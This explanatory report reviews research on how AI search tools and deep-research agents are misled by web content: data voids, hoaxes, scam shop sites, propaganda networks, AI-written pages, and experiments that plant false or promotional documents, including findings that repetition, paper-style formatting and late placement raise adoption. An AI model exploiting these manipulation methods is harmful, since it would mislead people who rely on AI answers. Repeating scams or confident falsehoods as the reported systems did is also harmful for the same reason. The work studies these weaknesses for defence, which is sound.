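Even when few pages cover a subject, a page can't benefit from the lack of competition unless it is in the index. Being on an established website also gave pages a clear advantage with Gemini and Sonar Pro. Other sites linked to that website, so its popularity may have contributed. But it was also more than six years old, and Google indexed it differently from the new websites. The experiment can't separate these effects. ChatGPT cited or used pages from the new websites that Google knew about at least as often as pages from the established one.

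A careful model can sometimes recognise a bad page even when the search returns nothing better. The Decoder reports that an AI Overview presented "Kyloren syndrome", a disease from a parody of a medical paper, as real. ChatGPT's search identified the source as satire, and Perplexity didn't cite the paper.

Several systems have repeated other hoaxes as fact. In 2024, a researcher posted online two papers about an invented eye condition, one of which included the words "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, according to ThePrint, Copilot called the condition "intriguing and relatively rare", Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor, and Perplexity reported that it affected one person in 90,000. Some scientists also cited the papers, according to Smithsonian magazine.

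### Answers before the facts exist

Questions about events that haven't happened are an extreme kind of data void. When an AI Overview named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match that hadn't started, no page could have reported a real result. The satirical post behind the answer may have seemed the best match because it was the only cited page that answered the question as asked. A correct answer would have said that the fight hadn't taken place, which the model could have worked out from the date of the match.

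Google may be limiting this risk by showing fewer AI Overviews for current topics. Grossman and colleagues got them for only 8.1% of trending queries, compared with 93.8% of their political ones. That would make sense, because pages that attached claims to recent events were the most likely to appear in answers in Guerra's experiment, with odds 3.6 times the average across the five kinds of void. Pages supporting conspiracy theories were the least likely, with odds 0.3 times the average, possibly because the questions' wording made the models more cautious.

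The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has tested models while a rumour is spreading and nobody has published a correction. Just before it publishes a fact check, it asks Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about the claim. It has found multiple errors. Grok, for example, said that an AI-made image of burning ambulances showed a real arson attack in London. Vykopal and colleagues couldn't test this period because fact-checkers had already debunked the claims they used.

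### Small brands and private people

Small companies have fewer pages about them than large ones, so fraudulent websites have less competition. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, November 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi that the Verge first reported. Podqi asked three chatbots questions about roughly 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand's products and whether it had regional websites. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The risky sites included ones that impersonated real shops, posed as shops that had closed, or sold knockoffs.

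Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% warned the user. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, in 24% of such answers.

Smaller brands seemed most exposed, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky sites. Data voids would explain both patterns. A search for Lululemon finds the official shop, large retailers and years of press coverage, all of which compete with an impostor. But if a small brand has no French website, the best match for a question about its French website may be a fake one. Landymore gives no separate figures for small and large brands.

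Names of private people can also be voids, since hardly anyone has written about them. According to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the man and a partner allegedly cheated dozens of women out of $1.3 million.

### Flooding or data voids? The Pravda network

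Several chatbots have cited the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda. One main explanation is that the network floods the web with articles so that language models will pick them up, which critics call "LLM grooming". The other is that models cite its pages when they find little else about a claim, a gap known as a data void. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), who studied several popular chatbots, favour the second explanation, according to Guerra and colleagues.

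These explanations lead to different predictions. If flooding works by volume, Pravda pages should appear even in answers about subjects that many reliable outlets cover. If voids are responsible, the pages should appear mainly in answers about obscure claims and become rarer once reliable pages address those claims. The citations that Vykopal and colleagues found in answers about the war in Ukraine fit either explanation, because reliable coverage of the war is plentiful but may include very little about a particular rumour. The low overall share of non-credible sources in their test suggests that flooding hasn't displaced reliable sources on well-covered subjects.

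A publisher may also get more citations within a void by publishing more pages. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on each of six invented topics. The ten systems cited the single article on one topic 24 times and the 20 articles on another 128 times, about five times as often, although differences between the topics may explain some of the gap.

Both explanations could be partly right. A network that publishes huge numbers of articles will cover many subjects that few others write about, and a list of citations can't show whether it meant to. A better test would compare models' answers about the same claims before and after reliable outlets write about them. Full Fact routinely questions models just before it publishes, which could provide the earlier answers. If the Pravda pages disappeared from the answers after reliable coverage appeared, a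 lack of reliable pages was probably the main reason models cited them. If they remained, volume or some other advantage would be more likely.

A subject can also seem to have few pages because publishers have blocked an AI system from reading them. *Synthetic Sources?* cites research showing that reputable news sites are more likely to block AI companies' web crawlers than sites with misinformation are. The system might then find only weak pages on an event that every major newspaper has covered. More reporting wouldn't fill this gap unless the publishers also allowed access.

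### AI-written pages

Language models have made it easy to publish pages on obscure subjects. *Synthetic Sources?* examined how many AI-generated pages AI search engines cite, using 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers ran the pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through Pangram, a program trained to distinguish human writing from AI text. It classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment.

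This figure depends on the detector's accuracy. If, hypothetically, Pangram recognised 90% of AI-written pages but also flagged 5% of human-written ones, the true share would be about 13%. Pages that a person wrote and then polished with AI are also hard to classify. More importantly, the detector classifies pages by authorship, not accuracy. An AI-written summary of a medical review may be more accurate than a blog post by a person who took supplement X and got better.

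*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested what happens as AI-written pages become more common. The researchers, from the South Korean search company Naver, used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions. They then added AI-written pages one at a time, until each question had 20 alongside its ten originals. For each question, a ranker selected ten pages, and a small GPT-5 model wrote an answer from them.

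The experiment used two kinds of added pages. The first were new articles that combined material from the original pages, as a content farm might. These agreed with the correct answer more often than the originals did (67% compared with 52%). The second were misleading articles in which a model had replaced facts with plausible errors, and only 38% of these agreed with the correct answer. The table shows the results with all 20 pages added. The keyword ranker was BM25, and the model-based ranker was the same GPT-5 model that wrote the answers.

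| Added pages | Ranker | AI-written share of the top 10 | AI-written share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keyword | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | Model-based | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Combined from originals | Keyword | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Combined from originals | Model-based | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | Keyword | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | Model-based | 0.1% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

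If the top ten had been chosen at random, 67% of it would have been AI-written. Both rankers gave the combined articles a larger share than that, yet accuracy barely changed. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because the answers remain good while almost all the evidence comes from pages that only repackage other pages. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

Misleading articles reached the top ten much less often than chance would predict under both rankers. Keyword ranking kept most of them out, and the answering model cited almost none of the rest, though Yu and colleagues call the 19% under this ranker a critical vulnerability. Accuracy with keyword ranking fell by 2.6 percentage points. This may be partly random variation, because accuracy with the model-based ranker varied between 66.6% and 69.0% as the researchers added misleading articles, even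 though almost none reached the top ten.

It is also unclear whether the model-based ranker detected the errors. The researchers required the combined articles to include distinctive keywords from the original pages, but a model that hadn't seen those pages wrote the misleading ones. The misleading articles may have ranked low simply because they matched the questions less well. A fairer test would put the same errors into articles that were otherwise as relevant as the originals.

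The experiment also kept ten ordinary web pages among the candidates for every question, enough to fill the top ten results, so a misleading article had to outrank at least one of them to reach the model. If a question had only two ordinary pages and 20 misleading articles, any ranker that returned ten results would have to include at least eight misleading ones.

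## Does position in the results matter, or only being in them?

In the supplement example, moving the medical review from fourth to third would bring it within the cutoff, so the model would read it. Moving it from third to first would change only the order of the pages the model reads.

A page's rank can matter in two ways. It determines whether the model receives the page at all (exposure), and it may affect how much the model relies on that page compared with the others it receives (weight). If rank affects only exposure, a search engine has to keep false pages below the cutoff, but the order of the pages above it doesn't matter. If rank also affects weight, a false page in first place could mislead the model even when nine correct pages follow it.

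### One false article in first place

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested how a single false article affects a model that searches. They had GPT-5 write four small imitation webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, about laws, companies and events that were invented to stop models from answering from memory. They also dropped every question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

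Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times with an ordinary search tool and ten times with an altered one. Each search returned the titles, snippets and web domains of ten articles, and the model could open any of them. The altered tool added one false but believable article at the top of the first set of results. For one question, the models had to find the largest penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a review that doesn't exist, and describes the correct figure as a common mistake.

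| Model | Correct answers, ordinary results | Correct answers, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right with either tool.

The models did little extra work to resolve the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and gave that article's figure with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including some with the correct figure, and still answered $8.7 million, so the error came from how it weighed the articles.

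People did much better with the same search tool, scoring 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The sample was only 50 questions from one of the four webs, so the drop amounts to two or three questions. The participants knew that everything was invented and that some articles might be false, though the models were also warned that not every source was reliable. Shah and Ozgur include the human scores only to check that the questions were answerable.

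The experiment compares search results that have a false article in first place with results that have no such article. GPT-5's drop of 47 percentage points could therefore come from the article's position, its content, or its mere presence. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge this. They suggest that models rely too much on the top result, but call this a hypothesis and leave tests at other ranks to later work. The article's content is also a plausible explanation, because an article that explains away the correct answer might be just as persuasive in tenth place.

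### The same documents at the front and at the back

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied position in the results in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They studied deep research agents, which plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, their system, MisKnow-Agent, made up a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. In one case, it claimed that a chemistry program has a new setting that solves a known modelling problem, but no such setting exists.

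The researchers added the documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different language models. In most tests the documents looked like papers from leading institutes, the most persuasive kind. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it as its own. No report did so without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with a single one.

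To test rank, Zhu and colleagues took up to three false documents already in a list of results and moved them to the front, moved them to the back, or left them spread out where their relevance had placed them. Adoption was 66.2% at the front, 65.5% when spread out and 64.5% at the back, and it varied by no more than 6 percentage points for any combination of agent and model. Chance alone could probably produce differences this small, since a separate test with three documents of the same kind gave 61.0%.

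These documents were above the cutoff in every condition, so the test held exposure constant and varied only what could affect weight. The researchers also measured exposure directly, using this equation:

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a false document × adoption rate in those tasks

The equation is exact here because no agent adopted a false conclusion without retrieving a document that supported it.

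| Language model | Agent | Retrieved a false document | Adopted it once retrieved | Overall adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

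With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow adopted false conclusions more often than WebThinker mainly because it retrieved the false documents more often. With Qwen3.5-397B, both agents retrieved them almost every time, and the gap arose after retrieval. Only the gap for Intern-S1-Pro was statistically significant. The final reports alone don't show which kind of failure occurred, and the two kinds need different fixes. With Intern-S1-Pro, better ranking could have helped WebThinker even less than DeerFlow, because WebThinker already missed the false documents in 28% of tasks.

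### When a document arrives, and how many there are

The timing of a false document's arrival mattered far more than its place in a list of results. Zhu and colleagues found that 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents appeared in the agent's first search, and 44.2% did when they could appear in later searches. When they added the documents just before the final writing, adoption rose to 85.5%, ranging from 77% to 94% across the six combinations. These late documents were at the end of the last list of results, so adoption was highest when the documents were in the lowest position.

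One explanation is that an agent that reads a false document early has time to find evidence against it or to fill its notes with other material. The results fit this explanation. WebThinker, which compresses what it reads into notes and drafts its report section by section, had an adoption rate of 27.7% after early exposure and 87.7% after late exposure. DeerFlow, which passes documents on more directly, had a smaller increase, from 53.3% to 83.3%. Alternatively, models may give extra weight to whatever they have read most recently. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

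Adding more false documents had little effect on the open-source agents:

| False documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports adopting the false conclusion | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Liu and colleagues on invented topics, in which 20 articles received about five times as many citations as one. But those articles had to appear in live search results first, and each extra article gave another chance of that. In the test of the open-source agents, retrieval was close to certain for most combinations, at least with several documents in the pool. Extra copies can therefore make retrieval much more likely but still add little once the model has one of them.

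Google's Gemini Deep Research behaved differently. Its adoption rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then stayed between 50% and 56%. The researchers couldn't alter Google's search results, so they left Gemini's web search on and supplied the documents as user files, which Gemini may treat differently from web pages. They also couldn't test rank this way, so the finding that rank hardly matters applies only to the two open-source agents.

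### Swapping two results

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, and found that the order of results had large effects. They built 200 small collections of invented documents, each paired with a question, such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. In each collection, three documents named the right person and two named the wrong one. The first page of results always showed one document for each name and one unrelated document. The wrong name came first in half of the runs and the right name in the other half, with nothing else on the page changed.

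| Model | Increase in wrong answers when the wrong name came first (percentage points) | Runs in which the model declined to choose |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% |

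The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty answers for a reliable estimate. GLM-5's figure is small partly because it often declined to choose, which can't count as a wrong choice.

The researchers also gave the models all five documents in full, without a search tool. The order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models, but Qwen3-Next gave 7.5 percentage points more wrong answers when a wrong document came first. Searching may not be what makes models sensitive to order, because the evidence differed too. The five documents favored the right name three to two, while the first page of search results had one document for each name. Each agent could make only three tool calls, counting both searches and opened documents. An agent that searched once and opened both documents had little reason to prefer either name, so the order may have decided its answer.

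Order seems to have affected the models in different ways. When the wrong name came first, Opus 5 opened a document with the right name in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142, so position probably mattered mostly by influencing what the model opened. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document with the right name in 193 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them, so position probably changed the weight it gave to text it had read. The documents were typically only 17 or 18 words long, and a real page would give a model more information.

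### When the model's own query changes the ranking

The wording of an agent's query can also affect which pages it sees. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol then included that answer in 68% of its queries, compared with 15% when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matched keywords, so these queries favoured documents containing the wrong answer. The search returned at least one document supporting the right answer in only 34.5% of runs, down from 75.5%, and accuracy fell by 42 percentage points.

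GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer only in runs where it hadn't opened a document supporting the right one. MiniMax M2.5 found such documents about as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 21.5 percentage points. It repeated the user's mistake in 45% of the runs where it opened one. Getting the right page into the results would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than MiniMax M2.5.

### Position when the model gets the full text

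Citation counts can make position look more important than it is. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded GPT-5.4 answering everyday questions with real web searches. Each search returned up to 10,000 characters of text from each of five pages. The model cited 85.1% of the pages that initially appeared in first place and 42.8% of those that initially appeared in fifth. But search engines try to put the most useful pages first, so a gap like this would exist even if the model ignored the order.

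The researchers therefore replayed the saved conversations with two pages that supported the same fact swapped, leaving everything else unchanged. Across 113 pairs, pages were cited 7.9 percentage points more often in the higher position, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In another 56 pairs, the difference was zero. Most of the original 42.3-point gap probably has other causes. This is good evidence about how position affects which pages get cited, but it is little evidence about how position affects the truth of the answers, because the two pages in each pair agreed.

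Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured whether agents repeated false recommendations. They planted pages promoting particular products and services in results about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, moving three planted pages between the top, middle and bottom of the results made little difference. The choice of language model mattered much more. Across all their attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product or service, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 31.4% of the time.

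Earlier research found that position mattered more. Language models tended to use text at the beginning and end of a long prompt and overlook the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, argue that experiments exaggerated this effect by placing one useful passage among irrelevant ones. Real search results also contain misleading passages, which benefit just as much from a good position.

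One experiment separates the effect of a misleading passage's presence from the effect of its position. Qwen 2.5 7B received five passages, with the useful one first, and answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the other four were harmless. Replacing the third passage with a strongly misleading one reduced accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, to 75.1%. Putting the misleading passage fifth instead, closest to the question, reduced it by another 2.2 points, to 72.9%.

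With real search results, reordering the passages had almost no effect on accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B answered 74.3% of questions correctly with the top five passages in their original order, 74.4% in reverse order and 74.6% in random order. Qwen's accuracy varied more, from 68.5% in the original order to 71.0% in random order. But none of the orders Cuconasu and colleagues designed for the models did significantly better than a random one. These models are old and fairly small by current standards, though order had a similarly small effect on the newer GPT-5.4's citations.

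### Choosing from a list of options

Models also seem less likely than people to choose whatever is at the top of a list. In a simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents chose between three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, wherever it appeared in the search results. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third one listed up to two thirds of the time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports that position bias was low for most language models and higher for people.

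If the same is true of web results, models would entrench high-ranking pages less than people do. The feedback in Cho and Roy's model depends on people clicking mostly on the top results, so an agent that picked evenly from the whole list would not create it.

However, agents in the simulated market strongly favoured the first business to send them an offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In deep research, the documents that arrived last had the most influence. The results may differ because a shopping agent can stop at the first acceptable offer, while a research agent collects material and writes at the end.

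### Pages that the model never opens

A page can be in the results without the model reading it. Many search tools give the model a snippet from each page and let it decide which pages to open. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, measured how often models open none. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as athletes' clubs and companies' chief executives. With OpenAI's web search, GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. In one case it got 18 results, opened none, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over.

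The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same saved lists of ten results. The share of cases in which a model opened nothing ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Luna's share dropped to 9.9%, so how often a model opens nothing depends on the search tool as well as the model.

| How far the model read | Outdated answers | Answers with a citation that contradicted them |
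|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Weaker models may account for part of this gap, since qwen3-8b opened the fewest pages and was the least accurate on direct questions. A follow-up gives better evidence that reading the page helps. Gemma-4-31b endorsed an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page in the results, and it opened no pages in those 14. When Walters and colleagues put the page in its prompt, it never endorsed the claim. The same change reduced errors from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49 for qwen3-8b.

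To see why a page in the prompt sometimes fails to change a model's answer, the researchers examined models' internal calculations, which pass through a series of layers. They gave qwen3-8b a list of facts that included an athlete's old club, followed by a page naming the new one. When it answered wrongly, the new club was ahead in some of the later layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers, so the page had affected the model but not enough to change the answer.

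Snippets are often sufficient, which helps explain why Luna still answered 93.5% of direct questions correctly with OpenAI's search. The snippets contained the current figure or fact for 45 of the 50 finance questions, but for only 5 of the 62 on drug label changes. A model that reads only snippets is therefore at a particular disadvantage with detailed medical questions, even if the right page ranks first.

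### Why the results on rank differ

The order of results can favour a true claim over a false one, or the reverse, only if both appear. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a document naming the right person always appeared beside the one naming the wrong person. Some of the false conclusions in the deep research experiment concerned things that don't exist, like the setting in the chemistry program. There is probably no web page saying that this setting doesn't exist, so the false documents filled something close to a data void. In a void, a false document may mislead the model just by being in the results, whatever its position.

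The agents also differed in how much they could look at before answering. Xiao and Yu's agents had to answer after three tool calls, so the top result could easily be a third of what they saw. A deep research agent gathers material from many searches, so a document's rank in any one of them may have little influence on the final report.

Order probably matters more when the model has to choose which pages to open. The effects were small or absent in the tests that supplied the full text of every page or passage, and Opus 5's errors occurred only when it hadn't opened a document with the right name. So some of rank's apparent effect on how much weight the model gives a page may instead be an effect on exposure, since a page can make the cutoff without most of its text reaching the model.

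None of this shows how much of GPT-5's collapse in the Synthetic Web experiment was due to position. A direct test would put the same false article in first, fifth, tenth and eleventh place for the same questions, and keep it out of all later searches. With ten results per search, comparing tenth and eleventh place would measure the effect of being in the results, and comparing first and tenth would measure the effect of position on everything the model does afterward. Ideally, the researchers would run the test with both snippets and full text.

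For supplement X, the experiments suggest that getting the medical review above the cutoff helps more than moving it to the top, if the model reads the full text of every page it receives. Putting the review first might help a model that reads only snippets or opens only one page. But with a cutoff of four, a model that reads every page still has to weigh one medical review against three pages that agree with each other.

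## How models choose between conflicting sources: reputation, majority and repetition

With a cutoff of four, the model in the supplement example receives the health blog, its near-copy, the shop's page and the medical review. The answer is yes in the first three and no in the review. The model might follow the review because medical reviews are usually reliable, or the blog because many people read it. It might choose the majority answer, or it might answer yes just because the blog's sentences appear twice in its input.

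A model choosing between conflicting sources could use four cues: the kind of source, its popularity, the number of sources that agree, and repetition. These cues are hard to separate on the web because a popular claim tends to have many sources and many copies. Researchers therefore write the conflicting texts themselves and change one cue at a time.

### Invented people and invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of tables that differed in a single fact. In one pair, the tables agreed on Sarah Kim's job, height and eye colour, but one gave her birth date as October 1986 and the other as August 1987. The model had to pick one. All 7,440 pairs were about fictional entities, such as people, companies and buildings, so the models couldn't answer from memory.

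The sources, also fictional, included government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Many models tend to choose the first or second option whatever it contains, so the researchers showed them every pair in both orders.

A model might also find one date more plausible than the other. To isolate the effect of the source, Schuster and colleagues measured how much the model's answer changed when the tables carried names:

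source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources named)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A instead of answer B. Suppose a model gives October 1986 a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when the table with that date has the registry's name on it and the other has a newspaper's, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

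All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one labelled "No source available". Their combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

The source a model says it trusts does not reliably predict which one it will favour when sources conflict. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually expressed the same preference they had shown with the tables, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, a model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when it had to settle a conflict.

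### Popularity as a second filter

Schuster and colleagues also compared sources of the same kind that differed in popularity. They gave some newspapers an invented circulation of 25,000 or more and others 5,000 or less, and compared social media users who had at least 1,000 followers with users who had fewer than 100. All 13 models tended to favour the more popular source. This preference vanished when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers.

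Popularity can therefore influence an answer twice, once when the ranking selects the pages and again when the model weighs them. A model that treated a page's high rank and its large readership as separate signs of reliability would be counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, a page's popularity raised the probability that it was true from 50% to 60%. Counting popularity twice would raise the probability to 69%.

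It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Web pages seldom state their circulation, so a model would usually have to infer an outlet's popularity from its name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested whether models' preferences for real news outlets were linked to how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the preferences. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Follower counts had inconsistent effects in their tests, with some models favouring sources with fewer followers.

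### Counting sources and counting text

To compare reputation with numbers, Schuster and colleagues put the most trusted kind of source against one of the least trusted. A government agency gave one answer and a social media user gave the other. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

- Two different users each had their own table, and the two tables were identical.
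- Two different users appeared as the sources of a single table.
- One user's table appeared twice.

The numbers below are the average changes in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one user and one table.

| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One social media user | starting point | 30.04 |
| Two social media users | 6.17 | 33.90 |

Repeating the table had about five times the effect of naming a second user. When the table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media answer, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models stayed with the government. So the models were mostly counting text, and what looks like a preference for the majority in the 33.90 figure is largely a preference for repetition. (The averages ignore the direction of each change, so even the 6.17 may include some movement towards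 the government.)

Most models also preferred an unsourced table that appeared twice to a sourced table that appeared once. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A statement seems more accurate to them if they have encountered it before.

Unlike in ordinary search, the models in Schuster and colleagues' set-up had to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning step by step, and the evidence was in tables, with both answers equally plausible. When "Can't be answered" was added as an option, most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the tables settled the question, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order as before. But the models are all smaller and older than the leading ones of 2026, and a model that can reason might detect that the same table appears twice. Further training also reduced the bias considerably in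 one small model.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary documents instead of tables. It collected 15,058 retrieved documents on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions. On average, repeating one document in different words changed the models' answers more than adding documents with distinct evidence.

### Copies, rewordings and a warning note

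Newspapers reprint stories from agencies such as Reuters, so the same text can appear at several outlets. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and must have missed many copies in the rest.

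They then tested whether language models treat such copies as confirmation. They gave four models short reports of 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true or false. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Reports the model read | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
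| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that all reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because nothing in the reports distinguished them. Accepting a false claim here is therefore not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. The important measure is how much a copy adds to the effect of the first report, which ideally would be nothing.

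Copies from different outlets had a large effect on the two small models. Copies from a single outlet had no effect on Llama 3.2, which seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues, who found that repeating one source's table swayed every model, including the 3B version of Llama 3.2. But the tasks differed. In the earlier experiment, the model had to choose between two answers, so even a small influence could change its choice. In this one, it could reject a claim even though no source contradicted it. The effect of repetition may therefore depend on whether the model can reject every claim it is shown.

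Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with identical copies. Its acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant increase. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Giving more weight to differently worded reports is sensible, since reporters who work separately rarely write the same sentences, but a language model can reword an article in seconds. When Metales and colleagues added a note that the three reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell to 36%.

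The note about reprints had too strong an effect. Three reprints of one story provide about as much evidence as one report, so Gemini 2.5 Pro should have accepted around 64% of the claims. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one. Labelling reprints might therefore stop a model from accepting accurate news.

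When the identical copies appeared under the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted them less often than copies from invented outlets (55% and 50%). The same text from three rival organisations may have looked suspicious.

What a model has already learned also affects which claims it accepts. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradicted facts the models had learned. Even when given three copies of a claim, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted only 16% to 31% of these. But they also rejected most legitimate updates to known facts, accepting 11% to 39%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's errors more often when the wrong answer is one to which they already assign a high probability. If "yes" was already a familiar answer about supplement X, the model would need less support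 to adopt the blog's answer.

### Authority and style in research reports

Zhu and colleagues tested deep research agents that had to write long reports from many searches, which is closer to real use than choosing between two tables. They varied the authority of the institution behind the false documents while keeping the paper format, and separately varied the format while keeping the authority high. The figures show how often the final report adopted the false conclusion.

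| False documents | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog article, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

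Attributing a false paper to a less prestigious institution made the open-source agents only slightly less likely to believe it, and false papers from low-authority sources still persuaded them nearly half the time. Format made a bigger difference. Papers were the most persuasive and posts the least in all six combinations of agent and language model. This may be partly because papers have room for methods, figures and caveats that posts lack, but anyone can format a false claim as a research paper.

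Gemini Deep Research was much more sensitive to authority. It adopted false conclusions from low-authority institutions in only 8% of cases. We can't tell whether this is good judgement or a strong bias towards impressive names, because every planted conclusion was false. A fair test would also include correct findings from low-authority institutions, to see whether Gemini ignored those too.

### News outlets with real names

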